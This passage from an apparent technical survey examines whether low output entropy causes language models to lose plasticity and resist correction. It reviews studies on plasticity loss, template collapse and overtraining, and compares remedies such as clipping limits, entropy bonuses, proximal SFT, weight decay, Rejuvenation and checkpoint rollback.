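These differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B, and its scores typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across random seeds, about as much as the entire range in the table. The base model scored 0.0 despite having the most varied outputs, perhaps because it could not follow instructions.

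Reasoning training also does not seem to keep models easy to steer with a prompt. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems using SFT and RL. Both methods improved reasoning but made the models worse at following users' instructions.

Internal steering and prompting can also affect the same model differently. Clark found that the final Think model scored −0.4 on honesty questions whether it was told to be honest or dishonest. Internal steering moved its answers in opposite directions, to +0.6 and −0.2. Clark treats this as preliminary evidence, but like the quick repairs by training, it suggests that a model can keep an alternative behaviour that a prompt no longer brings out.

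## Is low entropy the cause of the difficulty or a sign of something else?

Psychologists reported around 2000 that trained neural networks can lose the ability to learn. Many of the networks that researchers have studied since then do not output probabilities, so the problem does not require low output entropy. Low entropy could still cause the problem in some language models, or it could simply result from the same long training that harms a network in other ways.

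### Plasticity loss before language models

Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse. An RL agent controlling a simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although the task had stayed the same.

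Networks that lose plasticity usually change internally as well. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) tracked three such changes in networks that learned a long series of digit-recognition tasks:

- **Inactive units.** In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is below a threshold. If this happens for every example, the unit receives no gradient and training cannot easily revive it. In one setting, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks.
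- **Growing weights.** The average size of the weights rose steadily. An update of a given size makes less relative difference to a large weight than to a small one.
- **Loss of rank.** The effective rank of a layer is roughly the number of independent patterns its units produce. As it falls, more units duplicate one another, leaving fewer features from which to build a new answer.

These changes accompany plasticity loss, but none of them reliably predicts it. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained 128 agents on small RL problems, pausing regularly to test how well a copy of each network could learn random new targets in 2,000 steps. They examined weight size, inactive units and two measures of rank. For each measure, higher values went with better learning on one problem and worse learning on another.

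Lyle and colleagues instead point to the loss surface, the loss as a function of all the weights. On a sharp surface, a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot, so training easily overshoots. The loss of their older networks fell more slowly and erratically, but the networks did not get stuck at a poor solution. In another experiment, they compared a network in training with a copy whose weights moved by random steps of the same size. In the trained network, the surface sharpened faster and the updates for different examples began to conflict. The loss of plasticity therefore came from the direction in which training moved the weights as well as the distance they moved.

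Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* that networks lose plasticity as their loss surface loses directions of curvature, and that earlier explanations fail in some settings. Losing directions of curvature is compatible with a sharper surface, because a surface can become steep in a few directions and flat in most others. A learning rate low enough for the steep directions would then make little progress in the flat ones.

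Neither account involves entropy. Most of Lyle and colleagues' networks estimated the reward each action would bring, so they had no output probability distribution that could collapse.

However, Lyle and colleagues also describe a way near-certainty could cause damage. A network that has memorised its training labels has tiny gradients. When they replaced the labels with new ones, the gradients suddenly became large, but Adam was still dividing by an average based on the small ones. This made the updates so large that most of the network's units became inactive. A developer who corrects a near-certain language model without resetting the optimiser could have the same problem.

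*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a lack of good data could explain the failure to learn. The agents controlled a simulated four-legged runner and used Soft Actor-Critic, an RL algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. One agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 data points before training normally, and it had not recovered after almost a million further steps. A second agent made nine updates per step instead of the usual one and also performed poorly. But a newly initialised agent learned quickly from the second agent's recorded experience, so the data was good enough and the problem was in the second agent's weights.

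### Raising entropy without repairing the network

The most direct test of entropy comes from image classification. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a network on half of a dataset until it converged, then on the whole dataset. A network trained on the whole dataset from the start classified new images more accurately, scoring 78.0% compared with 74.4% on one dataset and 41.4% compared with 35.0% on another. Even a few passes over the first half lowered the final accuracy.

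Ash and Adams then tried to make the network less certain. They shrank the weights of the last layer, and in a separate experiment they penalised confident predictions during training. Neither closed the gap, but shrinking the weights in every layer and adding a little random noise did.

Apart from any constant terms, halving the last layer's weights halves every logit, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 2. Ash and Adams therefore raised the entropy without changing the rest of the network, and the harm remained. This is strong evidence that low entropy was not the main cause in these networks.

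Ash and Adams's experiment does not rule out that low entropy contributes to the difficulty. Their successful method shrank the weights, which also raised entropy sharply, because multiplying every weight in a simple L-layer network by λ multiplies the logits by λ to the power L. This increased the loss on familiar images and brought their gradients closer to those from new images, which Ash and Adams think is why the method worked. The experiment also differs from correcting a chatbot with rewards, because the network received the right label for every image and never had to find a rare answer by sampling. The partly trained networks were less accurate on held-out images, but they learned the training data faster than fresh ones.

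### Language models that lose plasticity during pretraining

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

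At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. In the largest model, average loss during Vietnamese training fell by more than 1.5%. Eventually, further training made every model slower to learn Vietnamese. This decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each language, so outdated optimiser averages cannot explain the decline.

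They fitted a curve to the point at which each model began to decline:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token stages and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The curve predicts that it would begin at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be past that point. This prediction extends the curve to a model about 25 times larger than any in the study, and the measured declines were small.

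Models with 5 to 27 million parameters also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt task changes are not necessary for plasticity loss. However, the 27-million-parameter model declined later than it had with separate languages.

No internal measurement explained the decline in every model. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while the model kept getting worse at learning.

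*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. The paper compares checkpoints from 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after the same instruction tuning it scored up to 3% lower than the earlier one on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

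The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, loss increased more in the models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also increased loss on ordinary web text more in those models.

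They call this progressive sensitivity and derive it in a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². It also gives noise another way to do harm, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

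If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of size 1 lowers the loss after noise by 0.5, but learning one of size 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Further pretraining therefore starts to raise the loss after noise once the remaining features are small enough.

The title of the paper slightly overstates the difficulty of learning. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, long pretraining worsened the final result on the new task for only two of six datasets, but it increased the damage to general language modelling for four.

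Neither study reports how concentrated the models' outputs were. But a model can only minimise its loss on varied web text by spreading its probability over many continuations, so these models are very unlikely to have been near-deterministic. The Vietnamese test supplied the correct next token every time, so the slower learning cannot be explained by the model rarely sampling that token.

### Failures that entropy does not reveal

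Low entropy is not a reliable warning sign, because training can also fail while entropy is rising. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with RL, choosing settings under which training failed. Entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed in all four combinations of model and dataset.

They then estimated how each token's update would change the entropy, and discarded those that would raise it too much. This kept training stable in all four cases. When they also discarded updates that would lower entropy substantially, training failed sooner than with no filter. On one mathematics dataset, Gemma3-4B failed after about 250 steps instead of about 500. Both filters discard updates, so the first filter's benefit cannot come simply from training less. They did not test whether a collapsed model can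 learn a new behaviour, but their results show that raising entropy can destroy a model's performance.

Entropy can also stay high while a model stops paying attention to the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied models that reason through tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They divided the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

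H(Z|X) measures how much a model's reasoning Z varies for a single input X, which is what ordinary entropy measures track. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. If a model picks one of 16 stock paragraphs at random, whatever the puzzle, its reasoning has an entropy of ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, but a mutual information of zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

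One way to test whether a piece of reasoning depends on the input is to calculate how probable it would be after each prompt in the batch. If it does depend on the input, it should be most probable after the prompt that produced it. During training without the paper's remedy, this measure fell before performance did, while entropy remained high. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

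Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to rewards that barely vary between attempts at the same prompt. The gradient from the rewards is then weak, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus still act on every prompt with about the same force, so these two terms dominate the update. To test this, they ranked Sokoban prompts by how much the rewards varied between attempts, then ran four training runs, each using one quarter of the prompts.

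| Variation in rewards | Success | Dependence on input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The run with the least variation had higher entropy than the run on the second quarter, but succeeded little more than half as often. Ranking the two runs by entropy alone would have put the less successful one first.

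Dependence on input is also an unreliable guide. In another Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues trained only on the best and worst attempts at each prompt. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, even though the measure of dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

Measurements over several stages of fine-tuning may not separate the effect of entropy from that of other changes. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B's entropy fell from 4.34 to 3.21 over four stages. Its effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of the maximum, and its score after a fixed amount of training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. A short round of general training then partly reversed all three declines. Because the three measures moved together, low entropy could be either the cause of the lower score or a sign of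 something else. The paper is also weak evidence, since some of its tables list planned checks and expected interpretations instead of results.

### What each cause predicts

These studies and the earlier ones suggest three reasons why a model might be hard to change. The model may produce too few useful samples, which leaves RL with little to reinforce. Its weights may be damaged, or displaced to a region where updates work badly. Or the training signal may be weak, either because the rewards or examples barely distinguish the wanted behaviour from other behaviour, or because the update rule gives it too little weight. The table shows what to expect if only one of these reasons applies.

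| Cause | Further RL | Further SFT | Prompting | Higher sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few useful samples | Slow until good answers appear | Fast | May bring out the answer and so speed up RL | Speeds up RL |
| Damaged or displaced weights | Slow or unstable, even with good samples | Slow, or harmful to other abilities | Less reliable if the model no longer uses the instruction properly | No lasting benefit |
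| Weak training signal | Slow even when good answers appear | Fast if the examples clearly show the change | No direct effect | Helps only if the samples were too similar |

Varying the temperature is a useful test because it changes the entropy without changing the weights. In the earlier choice between an old answer and a new one with a probability of 0.001, a temperature of 2 halves the gap between their logits, which raises the new answer's probability to about 0.031. The chance that a group of eight samples includes the new answer rises from 0.8% to 22%.

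If the developer also divides the logits by 2 when calculating the updates, the idealised time for RL to reach an even split falls from 1,013 units to 154. With SFT, the time rises from 7.9 to 17.7, because the new answer was already in the data and each change to the raw logits now has less effect. A gain in RL but not in SFT would therefore suggest that the difficulty came from missing samples.

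Sampling at temperature 2 but updating the model at temperature 1 would be less useful. The higher temperature makes each new answer about 31 times more common, but the standard correction for the mismatch reduces the answer's weight by the same factor, so the average update stays the same. The developer would get a less noisy estimate of the same tiny gradient. In long answers, a high temperature also adds errors at every token, and text-davinci-002 was already incoherent at 1.9.

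Raising the temperature cannot fix a failed prompt, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely. In a choice between two answers, if the requested one still has a probability of 0.1% after the instruction, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases that to 3%, and even an extremely high temperature only brings it close to 50%.

### Which cause fits which finding?

When RL fails on a behaviour that a model almost never shows, the best explanation is that RL has too few samples of the behaviour to reinforce. RL worked much better after a little SFT in Clay and colleagues' experiment, and with a helpful prompt in Qu and colleagues', so the models could still learn. Low entropy can cause the difficulty in such cases, but only by making the wanted answer rare.

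Other results fit a weak training signal better. Mei and Osband's digit networks learned well once the update rule changed, so their weights were still usable. When trained with DPO, Bhatia and colleagues' models mostly kept their political stances until the preferred and rejected answers clearly disagreed with each other. Raising the sampling temperature could not have helped, because DPO was training on a fixed set of answers.

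Damaged or displaced weights best explain the declines during pretraining, and probably some of the problems after heavy SFT. A simple lack of signal would not explain why the model that trained on mathematics for 32 epochs learned less despite having large gradients. Zhang and colleagues' models became harder to change in both directions while losing general ability, which rare answers alone cannot explain.

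Progressive sensitivity might also explain why Aphale and Liu's most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model and Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics model got worse so early in RL. A lack of successful answers cannot explain that early decline. If long training had made these models fragile, the first few updates could have done enough harm to make successes rare, leaving RL little to reinforce. Nikishin and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which a damaged agent collects worse data and so learns even less. Both teams that ran RL on these models could have checked for fragility by adding the same amount of noise to the weights of each checkpoint before RL.

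Failures of prompting need a different explanation, because prompting uses neither training samples nor gradients. Recognition training quickly restored steerability in Dierking and colleagues' models, which suggests that the weights had changed in a way that was easy to reverse.

The strong form of the hypothesis fits the evidence worst when a model is nearly certain but has none of these three problems. Schulz's copies with control over their rewards and Shen's SFT models both had very low entropy, but this did not noticeably hold back their later learning.

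## What keeps or restores a model's ability to change?

The right remedy depends on why a model is hard to change. If RL fails because the model rarely produces the wanted answer, keeping its entropy up should help. If long training has damaged or displaced the weights, the developer may have to move them back. Researchers have tried both, but have mostly tested whether the model then scores higher on the same task, and rarely whether it can learn to behave differently.

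### Keeping entropy up during RL

GRPO's usual upper clipping limit, a 20% increase per batch, mainly holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, because a 20% increase would put it at 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the limit lets rare tokens grow faster. An answer with a probability of 0.001 needs about 34 successful batches to reach one half under the usual limit, 25 if the limit is 28%, and 18 if it is 40%.

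The lower clipping limit stops tokens in unsuccessful answers from losing too much probability at once, which keeps alternatives available. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping at the lower limit raised entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduced it, with random rewards as well as real ones, so these effects don't depend on the model learning anything useful. However, NVIDIA reported in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) that a lower limit of 10% gave higher entropy but worse results than one of 20%, and that raising the upper limit to 40% gave the best scores.

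*UloRL* points out that a looser upper limit helps only if the developer makes several updates per batch, because the probabilities have not yet changed at the first update. It also reports that entropy grew out of control in one setup with a 28% limit.

Cui and colleagues' formula implies that entropy falls fastest when training reinforces tokens that are already likely. They therefore proposed two more targeted methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which act only on the tokens most responsible for the fall, those whose log probability and advantage are both well above average. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the selection rules. Clip-Cov discards the updates for a small random sample of these tokens. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by their contribution to the covariance between log probability and advantage, then applies a KL penalty to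 those at the top, so they can still change, but more slowly.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared these methods with several others and found that none was consistently best. Clip-Cov had the highest average score over five benchmarks for 3-billion-parameter models, and KL-Cov had the highest for 7-billion-parameter models. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

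The larger Clip-Cov model also failed suddenly. Its MATH500 score dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Once nearly every answer was wrong, the rewards no longer varied. Most updates then contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, so the method could not help the model recover.

*UloRL* uses a simpler rule, which skips mastered tokens in training only when entropy is below 0.2. A token counts as mastered if the answer was correct and the model gave the token a probability of at least 0.99. Always skipping these tokens made entropy keep climbing, but with the rule it stayed near 0.2 in three Qwen3 models. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 71.5% on two sets of competition problems, compared with 67.9% without the rule.

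### Why small bonuses and penalties may not be enough

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight w, to the reward. If a model chooses between two answers that earn 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the worse answer odds of e^(−1/w). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses a weight of 0.001, which would make these odds e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or zero in practice. Keeping the worse answer at 1% would take a weight of about 0.22. A small bonus can therefore slow a collapse, but the optimal policy still almost never gives the worse answer.

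The bonus is also weak once a model has collapsed. If the answer the developer now wants has probability q, the bonus pushes the gap between the two logits at the rate

w · q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q).

The gradient from the bonus contains the same factor, q(1 − q), that makes the gradient from the reward vanish. At q = 0.001 and w = 0.005, the push from the bonus is only 3.5% as strong as the average push from the reward, which is already tiny. But the bonus still acts when every sampled answer earns the same reward.

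A fixed weight for the entropy bonus is hard to choose, so some developers, including Jin and colleagues, apply the bonus only when entropy falls below a target. NVIDIA found that this method, a KL penalty and a higher clipping limit all reduced entropy collapse, but the target needed careful tuning. It chose the penalty and the higher limit for its final runs. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.6 also made training more stable, but only delayed the fall in entropy.

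A KL penalty preserves whatever variety the reference model has, along with its habits. This helps if the reference is a varied base model, but not if it is the overconfident model the developer wants to change. The latter may have been the case in Aphale and Liu's failed rescue. Fast-slow training avoids this conflict by putting part of the learning into the prompt.

### Limiting each step of supervised fine-tuning

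A developer can also protect a model before RL begins. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, apply RL's clipping rule to SFT. For each token in an example answer, they divide its current probability by its probability in a recent copy of the model. Training maximises this ratio, r, only up to a limit:

min(r, 1 + ε).

With ε = 0.28, training stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than in an earlier copy of the model. The training program replaces that copy every few steps, so the model can still change a lot in small stages.

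Entropy dropped after each pass over the data with ordinary SFT, but stayed steadier with the proximal version. The table shows average scores before and after the same RL training on mathematics.

| Model and method | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | Instruction following before RL | Instruction following after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary SFT | 48.0 | 52.4 | 54.4 | 53.9 |
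| Qwen2.5-7B, proximal SFT | 47.0 | 53.3 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SFT | 36.8 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, proximal SFT | 35.9 | 41.8 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

The gain in mathematics is only about a point. The difference in instruction following is much larger, and it matters because a developer can correct a model through its prompt only if the model follows instructions. The original models had scored 73.9 and 78.1 on instruction following. Ordinary SFT lowered both scores sharply, and RL on mathematics did not restore them. Starting with a short phase of ordinary SFT improved mathematics but lost nearly all of the advantage in instruction following, with scores of 55.1 and 33.1.

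Zhu and colleagues also tested switching from imitating answers to learning from preferences. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers in a dataset, then ran DPO. DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.2% to 17.0% after ordinary SFT and from 11.8% to 23.3% after proximal SFT. With twice as many steps of proximal SFT, the win rate after DPO reached only 19.3%, so some of the benefit may come from training less.

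Proximal SFT is slower than ordinary SFT. On mathematics, its best checkpoint for Qwen2.5-7B came after 1,300 steps rather than 700. The limit would slow a correction in the same way. If a token's probability can rise by 28% each time the program replaces the copy, a token that starts at 0.001 needs about 25 replacements to reach one half, or 200 steps at one replacement every eight steps. Proximal SFT may therefore be better for keeping a model adaptable than for correcting it.

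### Weight decay during pretraining

Protection can start even earlier, during pretraining. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, and many developers set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied this setting while pretraining models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety.

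Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual did better after fine-tuning, sometimes even when the base model was worse. On the reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. For the model with the longer pretraining, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706, but both settings gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning.

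Han and colleagues found three internal differences that might explain this. With more weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic and sentiment from the network's activations, the model overfitted its pretraining data less, and its attention matrices had lower rank. So low rank is not always a sign of lost plasticity, though this result concerns weight matrices rather than the variety of a layer's outputs.

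They measured plasticity by the final score on each task, so a model could do well because it started with more useful features, without learning faster from each example. They didn't test RL or the reversal of an existing behaviour, and they caution that a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity in very large models.

Weight decay might also protect a model during long SFT. Liu and colleagues turned it off to see the full effect of overtraining in the mathematics experiment, where 32 epochs of SFT harmed later RL. They kept it at 0.1 for their customer-service agent, where the harm was less consistent. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that weight decay was responsible for this difference.

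### Repairing an overtrained model

Liu and colleagues also devised a repair for models that have already had too much SFT, called Rejuvenation. It has four steps:

1. **Average the weights.** Each weight in the new model is halfway between its value in the overtrained model and its value in the base model.
2. **Find the overconfident tokens.** Both original models process the same example answers, and the procedure selects the positions where their entropies differ most. These are mainly connecting words in the reasoning, not facts or calculations.
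3. **Trace the confidence to neurons.** For each selected token, the procedure estimates how much each neuron raises the token's logit. Some neurons feed directly into the sum from which the network calculates its output. For these, the estimate multiplies the neuron's activation by how closely its output weights match the token. For the others, it multiplies the activation by the gradient of the logit, which is only an approximation.
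4. **Reset those neurons.** The procedure takes the 1% of neurons that contribute most to each selected token, combines the lists, and restores those neurons in the averaged model to their base values.

The table shows average scores for EvoLM-4B on the same eight benchmarks as before, with the same RL in every case.

| Starting point | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1% | 17.0% |
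| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, then averaging only | not given | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs, then Rejuvenation | 5.4% | 17.5% |

Averaging alone accounted for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained after RL. The benefit of the neuron reset is less certain, because it depended on how many neurons the procedure reset. Selecting 0.5% or 4% of neurons per token instead of 1% gave 16.7% and 15.6%, both worse than averaging alone.

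The repaired model is much less reliable until RL has finished. Its score fell from 31.7% to 18.5% on school mathematics and from 13.7% to 2.6% on a set of science questions. A developer could not release it in that state, and anyone choosing a checkpoint by its score before RL would reject it.

Results for the customer-service agent, Qwen3-8B, were mixed again. After RL, Rejuvenation raised the overtrained model's score on shop tasks from 70.3% to 77.0%, close to the moderately trained model's 78.3%. Liu and colleagues report improvement on the airline tasks too, but in their figures the score fell from 19.9% to 17.5%.

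Rejuvenation shows that at least part of the harm from overtraining is reversible. Averaging raises the entropy and moves the weights back at the same time, so the recovery does not show that low entropy caused the harm. The small, uncertain gain from targeting overconfident tokens suggests that the position of the weights mattered more than the low entropy.

### Rolling back a collapsed run

If entropy collapses during RL, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the collapse. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* while training a 9-billion-parameter model to research questions using web searches and images. Each attempt could include up to 75 rounds of tool use, and collecting the attempts for each training step took about 25 minutes for most of the run, so wasted steps took up a lot of time.

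Entropy normally falls as a model learns, so the trigger also requires the average answer score to have stopped changing. If entropy falls sharply while the score stays flat over several checks in a row, the program restores the model's weights and the optimiser's state from before the collapse. It then raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate by a quarter.

Tai and colleagues returned to the checkpoint from step 20 and trained for five more steps with an entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, the model moved away from its reference more slowly, and it scored higher than the original run had after the same checkpoint. Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense if the bonus has little effect on a collapsed model. But this was a single run that changed both settings at once, so it is unclear whether the bonus, the lower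 learning rate or chance caused the improvement.

### Resetting the reference model

NVIDIA used a different kind of reset in *Scaling Up RL* while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. A KL penalty kept the model close to a fixed reference model. As the two diverged, the penalty grew until it could dominate the updates and stall learning. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's running averages, without resetting the model's weights.

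During the first stage, the score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. After NVIDIA reset the reference model and the optimiser, training became stable and scores rose again. NVIDIA always reset the two together, so either reset could have caused the recovery. In the third stage, NVIDIA added instruction-following tasks, and the model improved on those too, but no comparison run shows how much the resets contributed.

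The same project includes a small example of RL correcting a habit. On logic puzzles, the original model kept putting its answers in the box it used for mathematics, although the prompt asked for a different format. It scored poorly even on simple arithmetic, but reached high accuracy after RL. On some harder types of puzzle, it often made no meaningful progress.

Resetting the reference can make a later reversal harder. In the earlier example with β = 10, RL raised an answer's probability from 60% to 92%. If the developer then reverses the reward, the new optimum gives that answer a probability of 17% with the original model as the reference, but 60% with the trained model as the reference. NVIDIA's penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, was probably too weak for this to matter, but a developer using a stronger penalty would do better to choose a reference without the unwanted behaviour.

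### Going back to the base model

The simplest way to undo overtraining is to restart from an earlier checkpoint. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, starting RL from the two-epoch checkpoint gave the same final score as averaging the 32-epoch model with the base model. Restarting works only if the developer kept a suitable checkpoint, and the developer has to repeat any useful training that came after it.

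Some methods try to keep the later training by treating it as a difference in weights. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, subtract the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's. They train the base model on new text, then add the difference back:

final weights = base + α · (change from new training) + β · (instruction-tuned − base).

When α and β are both 1, this is the same as the grafting that Nutter and colleagues later tested. Fleshman and Van Durme found that setting both to 0.5 worked well. They trained Llama 3 8B on news articles from 2020 and tested it with questions about those articles. The instruction-tuned model included the exact answer in its reply 19% of the time before this training, 22% after direct fine-tuning and 27% with RE-Adapt. On unrelated questions, direct fine-tuning lowered the figure from 34% to 22%, while RE-Adapt left it at 34%. These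 tests measured how well the model learned new facts, not how well it replaced old answers.

Shrinking the difference between a model's base and instruction-tuned weights can also change the model without further training. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tested this "partial adaptation" in 18 models on 21 tasks, with worked examples in the prompts. Every model did best with less than the full difference, and 17 beat both their base and instruction-tuned versions, by at most 2.5 points over the better of the two.

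The models often became worse at answering open-ended requests. With the setting that was best for the worked examples, Llama 2 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 16.6 points, though Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.9. The examples mostly required skills the models already had, so İrsoy and colleagues did not show that a model becomes better at following examples that contradict its usual behavior. They also didn't test whether the adapted models were easier to retrain.

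Rejuvenation and all the weight-difference methods need the base model. A company can use them on its own models, and outsiders can use them when a developer publishes both the base and finished models. Someone who can reach a model only through a website or API can't use them. Recognition training and Spectrum Tuning can be used without the base model, but still require the finished model's weights.

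### Tests with a changed objective

The table compares what happened after each method was applied, and the main cost to reliability or performance.

| Method | Later test | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Higher clipping limit | Same objective | Entropy may grow out of control |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Same objective | One Clip-Cov run collapsed |
| Entropy bonus | Same objective | Too much randomness if the weight is high |
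| KL penalty | Same objective | Preserves the reference model's faults |
| Skipping mastered tokens | Same objective | Entropy climbs if the rule is always on |
| Proximal SFT | RL on similar tasks, and DPO | Slower learning |
| More weight decay | SFT on new tasks | Sometimes a worse base model |
| Rejuvenation | Same objective | Much lower scores until RL is complete |
| Rollback with a stronger bonus | Same objective | Loses the steps after the checkpoint |
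| Reference reset | Same tasks, with one type added | Weaker tie to the original model |
| RE-Adapt | New facts | Little loss on the questions tested |
| Partial adaptation | No retraining | Often worse at open-ended requests |

The clearest test of changed goals comes from outside language models. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, trained agents on 12 control tasks, including simulated robots, while changing the goals or the physics. They argue that the entropy bonus should depend on how much the task has changed. If ξ is the size of the change and λ is the weight of the bonus, their bound on the loss at each step has the form

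C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly, and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. The sum is smallest when λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice the weight. The agents cannot observe ξ directly, so the method estimates it from errors in their predictions of future reward. Agents recovered faster from sudden changes with this schedule than with standard entropy settings, and lost less performance overall.

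A developer who changes a language model's reward knows when the change will happen, so they could raise the entropy bonus in advance. If the model already gives the old answer nearly all its probability, even a larger bonus may work slowly. The developer might do better to return to an earlier checkpoint or average the weights with the base model before raising the bonus. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination on a language model that has to reverse its answer.
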